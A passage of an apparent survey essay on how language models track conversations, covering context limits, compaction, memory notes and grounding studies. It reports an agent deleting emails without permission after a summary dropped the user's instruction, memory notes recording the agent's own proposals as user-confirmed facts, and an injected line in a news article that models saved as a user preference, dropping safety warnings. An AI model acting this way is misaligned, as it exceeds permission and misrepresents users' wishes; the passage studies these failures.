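The usual remedies are probably not enough. Summarizing the older part of a conversation loses nuances, and the summary may leave out what the user cares about. A larger context window costs more to run and doesn't help the model identify which parts of a long conversation matter. Retrieving old passages from storage works only as well as the search that finds them.

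The remedies also create the opposite danger of remembering too much. If a user talks about philosophy and later about a vacation, a model that retains both may put philosophical ideas into the travel plans. Sterken and Kirkpatrick compare this to what researchers call context collapse on social media, where people find themselves addressing friends, family and colleagues all at once when they would normally address them separately. They argue that a system needs to remember enough to follow the conversation, but not so much that it mixes contexts that should stay apart.

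### How much talk fits in a window

A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which would take about 83 hours to say at 150 words a minute. Two people who talked for an hour every evening would need almost twelve weeks to fill a context window of that size.

Many models released in 2026 have context windows of about 1 million tokens. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, list 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.05 million for GPT-5.4, but 400,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, give figures between 0.98 and 1.05 million for models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

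An evening of talking will not overflow such a window, but a written conversation can, because users paste in long documents. Agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task using tools, can also overflow it because they produce text much faster than people speak. Salle and colleagues used tests in which the average run produces several hundred thousand tokens.

An application may also give the model far less text than it can take. Simons reported in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (June 2026) that Google advertised a million tokens to paid Gemini subscribers, but one user put a chat's working limit at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Some users said that Google's AI Studio provided the full window. These were complaints rather than measurements, and Google had not yet replied. If the user was right, the chat would begin to lose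 material after the equivalent of 80 minutes of speech because of a limit in the product rather than in the transformer.

### How much of the window a model can use

A model may not use all the text that fits in its context window. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that models often missed information in the middle of a long input, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Papers by Zou and Tang and by Salle and colleagues still describe models as sensitive to where information appears, but the studies they cite for this date from 2024. Queen and Zou retested published findings on a set of models that included some released as late as September 2026, and found that the problem with the middle of a text had largely disappeared. Models still show limits on harder tests.

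Zou and Tang ran three models on tests of this kind. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of one-way links between points in a network. In one version the model has to name every point that links directly to a given point (its "parents"), and in the other it has to search outward from a point, one link at a time. MRCRv2 contains eight similar requests in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. The last test asks 20 complex questions about a new novel. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers on the first attempt:

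| Test | Length in tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | Qwen 3.7 Max | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks, parents | 256,000 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| GraphWalks, search | 256,000 | 31.6 | 60.0 | 55.8 |
| MRCRv2 | 256,000 | 53.8 | 79.8 | 40.2 |
| MRCRv2 | 512,000 | 45.4 | 36.2 | 42.6 |
| Novel | 400,000 to 700,000 | 60.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

All of these inputs fit well within the models' context windows, and the parents questions require only finding every link that leads to the same point. An answer that omits even one point counts as wrong. With partial credit, Qwen scored 87.2% on the parents questions and GLM 88.5%. Length doesn't explain every error, because GLM did slightly better on MRCRv2 with longer inputs than with shorter ones.

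Zou and Tang's scores show that a model's advertised window can be much longer than the text it can use reliably. They aren't evidence that models follow long conversations worse than people, because people couldn't do any of these tasks from memory. Zou and Tang also needed full reasoning traces, so the scores don't cover models that hide them.

### Reading with the notes in hand

Zou and Tang's main experiment tested whether a model's score depends on getting notes before or after a long text. They ran each problem five times, collected the reasoning traces, and supplied them as notes in a new attempt, with the question always last. The models scored higher with the notes first in 26 of 27 comparisons. On the parents questions, GLM got 83.2% right with the notes after the text and 100% with the notes before it. On the novel, the gains were only one or two percentage points.

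They tried other arrangements with DeepSeek V4 Pro on GraphWalks:

| What the model received, in order | Parents, % correct | Search, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text, question | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| Question, text, question | 53.0 | 33.4 |
| Text, question, text, question | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Notes, question | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| Text, notes, question | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Notes, text, question | 81.8 | 58.8 |
| Notes on other problems, text, question | 14.2 | 22.4 |

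When the notes came after the text, the model did no better than with the notes alone. Putting the same text after the notes raised its score on the parents questions by 38 percentage points. Seeing the question early or going through the text twice explains only part of this gain.

Zou and Tang explain the advantage with a proof about memory. Suppose Tom and Mara are choosing among four restaurants through a series of messages like "if it was going to be the Lotus, make it the pizza place". A reader who knows their first choice from the start only has to remember the current restaurant, which takes two bits. A reader who learns the first choice at the end has to remember where each of the four would have led, which takes eight bits because there are 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. In general, if the current state takes *b* bits, a reader who gets the starting point last may need *b* × 2ᵇ bits. For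 1,024 options, that is 10,240 bits instead of 10.

The proof applies to a reader who reads the text once and can't look back. A transformer can look back through its KV cache, so it doesn't necessarily have this memory shortage. Zou and Tang use the proof only as motivation. The more relevant restriction is that later tokens can't change the vectors at earlier positions. Notes at the end can direct the model's attention to the right lines, but the model has already processed those lines without the notes.

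Conversations usually put details before the remarks that show why they matter, which is the less helpful order for a model. When Tom mentions his knee, the model has already processed "Hill Street", before anything indicated that hills would matter. In a short exchange, it can easily connect the two when it processes the later remark. But if a late remark changes the significance of hundreds of earlier ones, the model has to make all of those connections afterward.

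People can go back over a conversation in their minds after learning something new. A second pass gives a model a similar opportunity, so the restriction applies to each pass rather than to every system that uses a transformer. A second pass takes a lot of computation, because after a change at the beginning of the input, the model can't reuse the old cache for anything that follows. Zou and Tang didn't test this approach on agents that work over many turns.

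### Replacing a conversation with a summary

Most agents use compaction when the context window is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95% of the limit. The model summarizes everything so far, the program discards the old text, and the model continues from the summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the coding agent Codex then warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

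A summary of limited size must eventually lose information. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses the example of an agent that records coin tosses. A summary of *B* bits can take at most 2ᴮ forms, but *n* tosses have 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Once *n* is greater than *B*, two different sequences must therefore have the same summary. They differ on at least one toss, and an agent that has only the summary will be wrong about that toss for one of them. The paper still concludes that agents can complete long tasks without keeping their whole history in the context window, though they may have to search a stored copy of it.

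Salle and colleagues found that compaction often does little harm to task performance. They tested agents that reproduced research papers, rebuilt software and trained small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when compaction came early and often as when it came late. Most of what the agents needed was in files they could reread.

The rules of the task were not in those files. When rebuilding a program, the agents were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summaries were supposed to include constraints that should persist. A rule left out of one summary can't reappear in the next. The averages may exaggerate how fast the losses build up, because the models that compacted most often also left out the most rules.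 GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent. The summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

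Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what can happen after a summary drops an instruction. They had an agent running on gpt-oss-120b suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, so the missing instruction wasn't the only cause.

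In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. They placed each instruction once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and in the chat version they made this material by joining an average of 128 unrelated conversations. Most of the summarizing models were also small. Their proposed remedy should still help in ordinary use. A separate program lists the user's constraints and attaches the list to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints.

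### Agreed or merely mentioned

A summary also has to record whether anyone accepted a suggestion. If Mara suggests the Lotus and Tom changes the subject, "dinner at the Lotus" is accurate as a record of what they discussed but not of what they agreed to.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents can tell the difference. In one case, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and moves on without answering in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. An agent gets credit only if it does both, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero.

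Given the full conversation history, four small models scored between 3% and 14%. The best combination of model and memory system scored 23%. One memory system that scored 75% on an existing test of updated facts scored only 11% on this one with the same model. In 71% of the errors made with the full history, the agent had usable evidence of what had and hadn't been agreed. Context window overflow and summarizing can't explain these errors, and a larger window wouldn't prevent them.

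Storing conversations as notes also misrepresented what users had agreed to. In two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals that users had never accepted appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. A person or model reading the notes later would mistake the assistant's ideas for the user's instructions.

DeepSeek-Flash did much better when the researchers labelled whether the user had accepted each proposal. It scored 4% with the proposals alone, 43% with the labels, and 73% with the labels and a chance to reason first. Chen and colleagues then built a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the other party accepted it and where it applies, with a check before any consequential action. With the full history available, the ledger raised DeepSeek's score from 6% to 56% and Qwen's from 13% to 49%. These models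 evidently make better use of a written record of what was agreed than of the conversation from which they could have worked it out.

Silence can mean agreement among people, as in Lewis's getaway car example. The researchers' stricter standard makes sense for an agent that can send messages or spend money, but people don't apply it to every suggestion. In a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly, and the agents responded to those two cases in much the same way. People might also disagree about some of these cases.

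### Notes that apply too widely

Chatbots that remember users across conversations usually extract short notes about them and add the notes to the input when a new conversation begins. A note may then affect answers on subjects the user wasn't thinking about when the chatbot wrote it.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer warns about carbon monoxide. Cahyono added one line to the stored notes, saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers", and counted how often the reply left out at least one critical point:

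| Model | Without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Gemini once kept the warning in a 23-word reply, so a short answer can include it.

The preference can also come from a document the model reads. Cahyono had the models summarize a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants, which said that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time, and 93% of Gemini's later answers and 84% of DeepSeek's lacked a critical point. Gemini's whole answer about the generator was "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku never saved the line. Most of the models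 did better when they listed what the user needed to know before looking at the notes.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents. Notes from harmless conversations made all five Claude models tested take unsafe actions more often than they did without memory. With notes, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from about 5% for Fable 5 to about 80% for Sonnet 4.6. The models nearly always took fewer unsafe actions with raw transcripts than with notes.

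This last result complicates Sterken and Kirkpatrick's dilemma, because it means an agent can mix contexts when it has kept too little. If remembering more caused the mixing, transcripts should have caused more of it than notes, since they contain more. A note such as "prefers short answers" leaves out the situation in which the user said it, whereas a transcript shows that Tom was in a hurry and asking about bus times.

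But keeping the situation isn't always enough. Chen and colleagues also tested arrangements that users had accepted only for certain circumstances. Even with the full history, the best model acted when it should and asked when it should in only 43% of cases. Labeling each arrangement as accepted or not did no better, with a best score of 42%.

### Whether to keep everything

Systems that never delete anything can also perform badly. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that saves procedures from earlier tasks and retrieves the most relevant ones for new tasks. When the researchers turned off deletion, the store grew to 269 procedures and the agent did worse than with a limited store, because outdated and redundant entries displaced useful ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, discusses the finding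 that an agent can do better with no memory.

Rewriting the notes can also erase useful information. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents that overwrote their notes at each step soon had no record that a website had rejected an action, and could repeat the mistake. The notes still contained this feedback after two steps in 26% of runs and after five steps in fewer than 1%. Agents that only added to their notes retained it better.

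The two results are compatible if a system stores everything but selects what to use for each question, as *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes. The system should leave "Mill Street" out of the model's input when Tom asks where the Lotus is, but must include it when he asks what Mara said first.

Giving a strong model the whole history often works as well as using a memory system. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared methods on a long conversation spread over 19 sessions. With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the memory system Mem0 got 78% of the questions right and the full history 74%. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 got 80% and the full history 92%, and with Claude Opus 5.5 both got 95%. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's objection that large windows are expensive is weaker here, because building the memory for Opus cost $25.88, while answering all 152 questions from the full history cost $17.84. Mem0 would have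 become cheaper after about 600 questions.

Memory systems do better in other tests. In one described in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), agents that managed a memory completed more than 80% of tasks that depended on earlier sessions, while agents that relied on a long context alone completed about 45%. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) found that, on one set of conversations, a DeepSeek model did slightly better with a ledger and a search tool than with the full history, and used 7% as many tokens. The benefit also depends on the model. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 gained the most from memory, and none of the memory systems reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash.

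The full histories in that DeepSeek experiment averaged about 32,000 tokens, less than three hours of speech, so they fit easily into any current context window. Results are much worse over longer periods. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes Memora, a test in which people mention, revise and contradict information across many separate conversations. When the questions covered three months, the best systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 on remembering. Most of the results come from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only spot checks on newer ones.

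### Compared with human forgetting

Sterken and Kirkpatrick contrast language models with speakers who "retain memory of their past statements". People retain less than this suggests, since they typically recall about a tenth of a short conversation minutes later. Both people and models can keep only a limited amount of a conversation, but a model with the transcript in its context window keeps far more than people do.

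If an application simply cuts off the oldest text, it removes Tom's nut allergy before a joke he made an hour later, because it selects text only by position. People, by contrast, tend to keep the gist, and a cue can bring back much of what they couldn't recall unaided. Mara may remember that they decided against the Lotus without remembering why. A model has no sign that part of the conversation has been cut unless the application adds one.

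But developers choose whether to cut text off this way. Compaction is closer to human memory because it keeps the gist and loses the wording. It can also produce similar errors. An agent may record its own proposal in its notes as the user's instruction, much as people remember hearing things they had inferred. If the application also keeps a transcript the model can search, the model can use a good cue to recover the exact words, which people can't reliably do.

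The finite window is therefore a difference of degree in how well a system tracks a conversation, but people and chatbots differ in kind in how the past affects them. Talking to Tom changes Mara's memory, and the change lasts into their next conversation without anyone writing it down. A conversation doesn't normally change a chatbot's weights, so anything it needs to remember must be included in its later input. This difference needn't be permanent either, because developers could keep training a model on its own conversations. Ding and colleagues' survey already includes methods that store what an agent learns in its weights.

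## How models check and repair shared understanding

A chatbot can have a whole conversation in its context window and still misunderstand what the user meant. People guard against this through grounding, which means checking that they understand each other and correcting mistakes, such as a wrong street name. If a user asks a chatbot to book a table for Friday, the chatbot can ask how many people are coming or assume two and carry on.

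### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how language models perform when a user doesn't say everything at once. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. They split the problem into five pieces. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts in later messages.

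Another language model played the user and chose which piece of information to reveal next. Nobody told the model being tested that more was coming. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to add, so a wrong early answer did not count against it if a later one was right.

The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six kinds, including code, math and database queries. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 92% to 71% on math. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when an instruction was split into just two pieces.

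Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lost ability and lost reliability. They ran each instruction ten times per model and computed two numbers from the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. With split instructions, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task but often failed. But these measures understate lost ability, because aptitude drops only when nearly every run fails. If a model solves a math problem in five runs out of ten, its aptitude on that problem is still 100.

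Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had enough information, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on those guesses. A final experiment supports this. After the user restated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when the conversation began with a list of the pieces. The model had all the facts in a single message both times, so forgetting can't explain the remaining 14-point gap. The difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

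The study did not compare the models with people, who also answer too soon and cling to first guesses, so it does not show how much better people would have done.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. The machine-learning conference ICLR gave the paper an award in April 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the concern about the models' age but judged that the conclusions still applied to the best models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

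*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks. The table compares two of its eight models with GPT-4.1 in the original study. Each cell gives the percentage correct with the full instruction, followed by the percentage correct with the instruction in pieces.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
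| Code | 97, 73 | 96, 93 | 97, 88 |
| Math | 92, 71 | 95, 77 | 95, 65 |
| Function calls | 95, 63 | 87, 41 | 95, 51 |
| Database queries | 93, 46 | 94, 43 | 94, 42 |

The newer models hold up much better on code but no better on function calls or databases. The comparison is rough because the later study scored only the final reply, while the original accepted a correct answer at any point. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks despite differing greatly in size, so the way the test is run may be limiting their scores.

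The same study tested proposals that the user raises and then rejects. For example, a user who is buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides against it. The order should stay the same, but average accuracy fell from 55% to 47% after such proposals, compared with 51% when the user only asked harmless questions about the requirement. After a rejected proposal, 60% of the new errors contained the rejected content, such as the two bags.

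Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found much smaller losses when users only added or changed details. They tested GPT 5.5 on school math:

| What the user did during the conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gave the whole problem at once | 99% |
| Added details twice | 96% |
| Changed details twice | 97% |
| Switched to a related task twice | 87.5% |
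| All of these, twice each | 80.5% |

Their simulated users were easier to follow because they held back fewer details and introduced new ones with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which show how the message relates to what came before. Even so, GPT 5.5 lost only three points on math when users added two details late, whereas splitting an instruction in two had been enough to make GPT-4o unreliable. GPT 5.5 did worse on search tasks, where its score fell from 65% to 46% when details arrived late.

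Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time after the user added to or changed the request, and 82% to 89% of the time after the user switched tasks. On database queries with task switches, restating the user's current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it got the whole request at once.

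The loss varies just as much in other tests. *SCB* (2026) applies the split-instruction test to voice systems, and four commercial ones scored between 5 and 25 points lower when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of opening requests and 69% of second follow-ups, but the automated judge had no access to earlier tool results, so some of that drop may be scoring error.

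### How often models ask

All these tests use simulated users. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations, following work from 2024 in which Shaikh and others found that models seldom produce grounding acts. They sorted what people and models do into three groups:

- Advancing acts show that understanding is going well. They include acknowledging a request, asking a follow-up question, or simply making the expected next move.
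- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. One can ask for clarification, or one can overrespond, which means giving more than the other person asked for.
- Addressing acts deal with a failure. A user can repair the misunderstanding ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"), reformulate the request, or give up and restart the conversation.

Two of their collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain conversations with OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each act, where the researchers give a figure:

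| Act | Users talking to a model | Models | Users talking to a person | People playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Overrespond | 0 | 45 | – | 5 |
| Repair | 18 | – | 3 | – |
| Reformulate | 5 | – | 4 | – |

Models asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as people playing the assistant. In their summary, the researchers report that models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification, but the people in that comparison were the models' users.

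The human assistants may have had less to clarify, because their conversations were mostly about things like hotel and train bookings, while chatbot users ask for stories and cover letters, which leave more open. But users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of turns with the models, six times as often as with a person, which suggests that the models should have asked more often. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

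A chatbot can overrespond instead of asking a clarifying question. If Tom asks for somewhere to eat, it can list six restaurants with directions rather than ask what he likes. This saves a turn but goes against the principle of least collaborative effort, because reading the list takes Tom much longer than answering a short question would.

Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages were repairs or other addressing acts. When the first message was one, the chance that the next was too rose to 30%. GPT-4o-mini labeled the acts, and its labels matched human annotators' labels reasonably well. The logs are from older models, so the rates may have changed.

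Counting acts such as acknowledgments can also mislead, because a model can write "I understand" without having understood. Shaikh and colleagues found that models acknowledged requests too readily. For this reason, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people solve a puzzle with GPT-4.1. The pair had to keep track of the puzzle's state, agree on how to refer to things and correct mistakes, so pretending to understand wouldn't help them much. The benchmark measures what they say, how efficiently they communicate and how much they improve. The study reproduced established findings about human pairs but also found clear differences when one partner was an AI.

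Some of the difficulty may come from the human partner. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to an AI.

### Prompts, personas and rewards

Sterken and Kirkpatrick trace poor grounding to the way a model gets its context. In one of their examples, Alice says she saw John at the library. Bob replies that studying won't help John in tomorrow's exam, and Alice says that John was reading a novel. Bob's reply reveals his assumption that John was studying, which Alice then corrects. Neither could have written that exchange down in advance as background.

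The user or developer describes the situation in a fixed prompt, and training gives the model a fixed identity, the helpful assistant, which it brings to every conversation. Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that both are poor substitutes for a context that speakers build together.

In the split-instruction tests, models do best with a complete, static prompt and worse when the same context builds up over several turns. The Decoder reports that when a conversation goes wrong, Laban's team advises users to have the model summarize all their requests and then start a new chat with the summary, which in effect turns the shared context back into a prompt.

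Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models guess early because their training rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies, which makes guessing rational. The models guess what a typical user would want, which is often not what the current user wants.

They also reasonably criticize the simulated user, who never objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next fact. In human conversation, a relevant reply is evidence that the previous turn was acceptable. If a chatbot says that Jay needs three hours and the user replies only that some snowballs melt, a person might also conclude that the rest of the calculation was fine.

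Liu and colleagues separated understanding a request from carrying it out by having a language model rewrite each conversation as a single complete request before the assistant received it. The rewriting model followed guidelines drawn from earlier failures, such as treating a solution as unsatisfactory unless the user had approved it. GPT-5.2's average score rose from 49% to 73%. With GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the score from 54% to 74%, while a memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised it only to 57%. The main obstacle was working out what the user was asking for, since the conversation already contained the facts.

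Sterken and Kirkpatrick's explanation overlaps with the reward explanation, because the assistant's fixed identity also comes from training. The two sides disagree about whether the problem can be fixed without changing the architecture. Liu and colleagues also doubt that better training alone would be enough, arguing that users leave out information that no model can recover from the conversation. In the split-instruction tests, however, the conversation contains all the necessary information by the last turn.

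### Teaching a model to wait

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights to handle instructions split across a conversation. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. In the first stage, the models learned from example conversations to hold off or ask for missing details until they had enough information to answer. In the second stage, one copy of each model received all the pieces in a single message, another received them over a conversation, and training pushed the second copy's final answer toward the first's.

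The researchers measured how much of the original gap this closed:

recovery = (score in pieces after training − score in pieces before) / (score in one message before − score in pieces before)

Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5% on math problems when it got each problem in one message and 44.7% when the problem came in pieces over several messages. After training, it scored 71.7% on problems given in pieces, a recovery of about 100%. The other models recovered between 75% and 100%. All but the smallest model kept nearly all of their accuracy on single-message problems, and four of the five used 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation because they no longer wrote long answers based on guesses.

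Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. After the first stage alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6%, having made less than half of its eventual gain, and it now withheld answers too often. The rest of the gain came from learning to use information scattered across several messages.

Prompting helped far less. The researchers told the models to wait until they had all the information, asked them to judge their own readiness, and used a separate check to block premature answers. These methods produced marginal gains and sometimes made the models perform worse.

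Training helps less when the user proposes a change and then drops it. *You Changed Your Mind* used a similar method on four models and raised their average accuracy from 40% to 51%. The gain was 13 points for ordinary split instructions but 7 points for dropped proposals. On math problems with a dropped proposal, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 38% to 23% after training.

### When a preference may have changed

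A model also has to judge when a question is worth asking. Dey, Das and colleagues studied this in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (October 2026) with users whose tastes change. One user says she prefers savory food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet. The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. The last row of the table shows what eight models did when they wrote their own replies.

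| Reply | Preference stands | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred: act on the stored preference | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| People preferred: ask for missing information | 2% | 27% | 20% |
| People preferred: check whether it still holds | 2% | 28% | 25% |
| People preferred: offer options without committing | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| People preferred: change course | 1% | 10% | 26% |
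| Models mainly acted on the stored preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shifted in the right direction, but much too little. The scoring somewhat understates their performance because it counts only the main strategy in each reply, and many replies both suggested something savory and asked a question.

When a preference was uncertain, the models chose an acceptable reply from four written options 82% of the time, but wrote an acceptable one only 37% of the time. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, they carried it out 95% of the time. In four open models, probes used the activations to classify preferences as settled, uncertain or revised with about 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But strengthening or removing that information hardly affected the replies.

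Dey and colleagues tried five ways of helping the models without training them, including explicit instructions, worked examples and a full history of the user's preferences. None reliably helped in all three situations. Several made the models generally more cautious, so they did better with doubtful preferences and worse with settled ones. This supports Sterken and Kirkpatrick's criticism of static prompts. An instruction to check before acting applies equally to every turn, but a good conversational partner checks only when there is a reason to.

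Training worked better. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, raised the share of acceptable strategies in the four open models from 48% to 55.5%. The researchers then added a reward for matching the strategy represented in the model's activations to what people preferred in that situation, which raised the share to 65.5%. Simulated users accepted 48% of the resulting replies, up from 43.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The drop in acceptance between users like those in training and new ones also shrank, from 7.5 points to 5. However, language models generated both the dialogues and the simulated users, so the gains with real people could be smaller.

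### What the same architecture can learn

After training, the models in *Found in Conversation* were still transformers with finite context windows and no persistent state, so those features can't have caused the part of the gap that training closed. This is strong evidence that transformers can, in principle, wait, ask questions and combine what a user says over several turns. It doesn't show that rewards for immediate answers caused the original behavior, because the training could have worked whatever the cause. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such rewards.

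A wrong guess is more harmful because a transformer can't erase its own earlier answer, just as it can't erase "Mill Street". The experiment in which GPT-4o got a full restatement of the problem suggests how much this leftover text can hurt. Training can reduce the harm by preventing the guess. It may also help when the wrong information comes from the user. In a preliminary test, simulated users gave the trained Llama-3.1-8B false values and later corrected them, and the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

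The remaining gap is harder to explain. Phi-4, the largest of the five models, recovered only 75% of its loss, and the experiments don't show whether more training would recover the rest. The experiments also used short conversations with cooperative users who eventually supplied everything the model needed. Real users may not do this unprompted, since someone planning a dinner, for example, may not know what information is missing until the other person asks.

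## What a model misses by not perceiving the shared situation

A chatbot may have to ask about things that anyone in the room could see. If Tom points at a cake in a bakery and says "that one", the baker can see which cake he means. "Here" and "now" similarly refer to the speaker's place and time, which a listener who is present already knows. A text model receives only what someone types, so it can't identify the cake from the words "that one" alone.

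Tom and the baker also know that they are both looking at the cake, which makes the cake a shared basis in Lewis's sense, like the lights going out in Stalnaker's example. A hidden camera above the counter could record the same cake without creating any common ground between Tom and whoever watches the recording.

Critics who say that models don't perceive the shared situation may mean that models have no senses, that they can't share attention with a user, or that they have no body and nothing at stake in what happens. Adding a camera and a microphone would address only the first objection.

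Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes common ground as the overlap between two people's internal models of the physical, social and mental worlds, and argues that language models have no stable representation of it. Fred and Barney lacked an overlap in the mental part after Betty's separate emails. Worden concludes that an AI system needs an explicit model of its common ground with the user, built with conventional software because engineers can't prove how a neural network will behave. This lack of proof is a reason to distrust a network's record of common ground, but it doesn't show that the record is usually wrong.

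### Talking without a shared view

People often talk without perceiving the same situation. If Mara phones her sister and mentions "the pizza place downstairs", her sister has to know that Mara is at work to work out which one she means, and so would a chatbot. People on the phone provide this kind of context by saying "I'm at the station" before they say "it's packed here".

Two people on a phone call mean the same time by "now", and each can hear the other hesitate. Letter writers don't share the moment, so they date their letters. A chatbot can get the time if the application adds it to the input. Otherwise it can't tell whether a user's next message comes a minute or a week after the last one.

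People can build common ground about things they both see through typed conversation alone. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people exchanged text messages to match pictures of baskets. (An LVLM, or large vision-language model, takes images as well as text.) The partners had separate screens and could not see or hear each other. They matched about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and more than 90% in the fourth.

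So this kind of success does not require perceiving one's partner. But people who write to each other also draw on a lifetime of similar experience. Mara's sister has climbed hills and been hungry, and she expects Mara to mention whatever matters and to say so if she gets lost.

### Learning words without the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because nothing in its training connects them to the world. They define meaning as a relation

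*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

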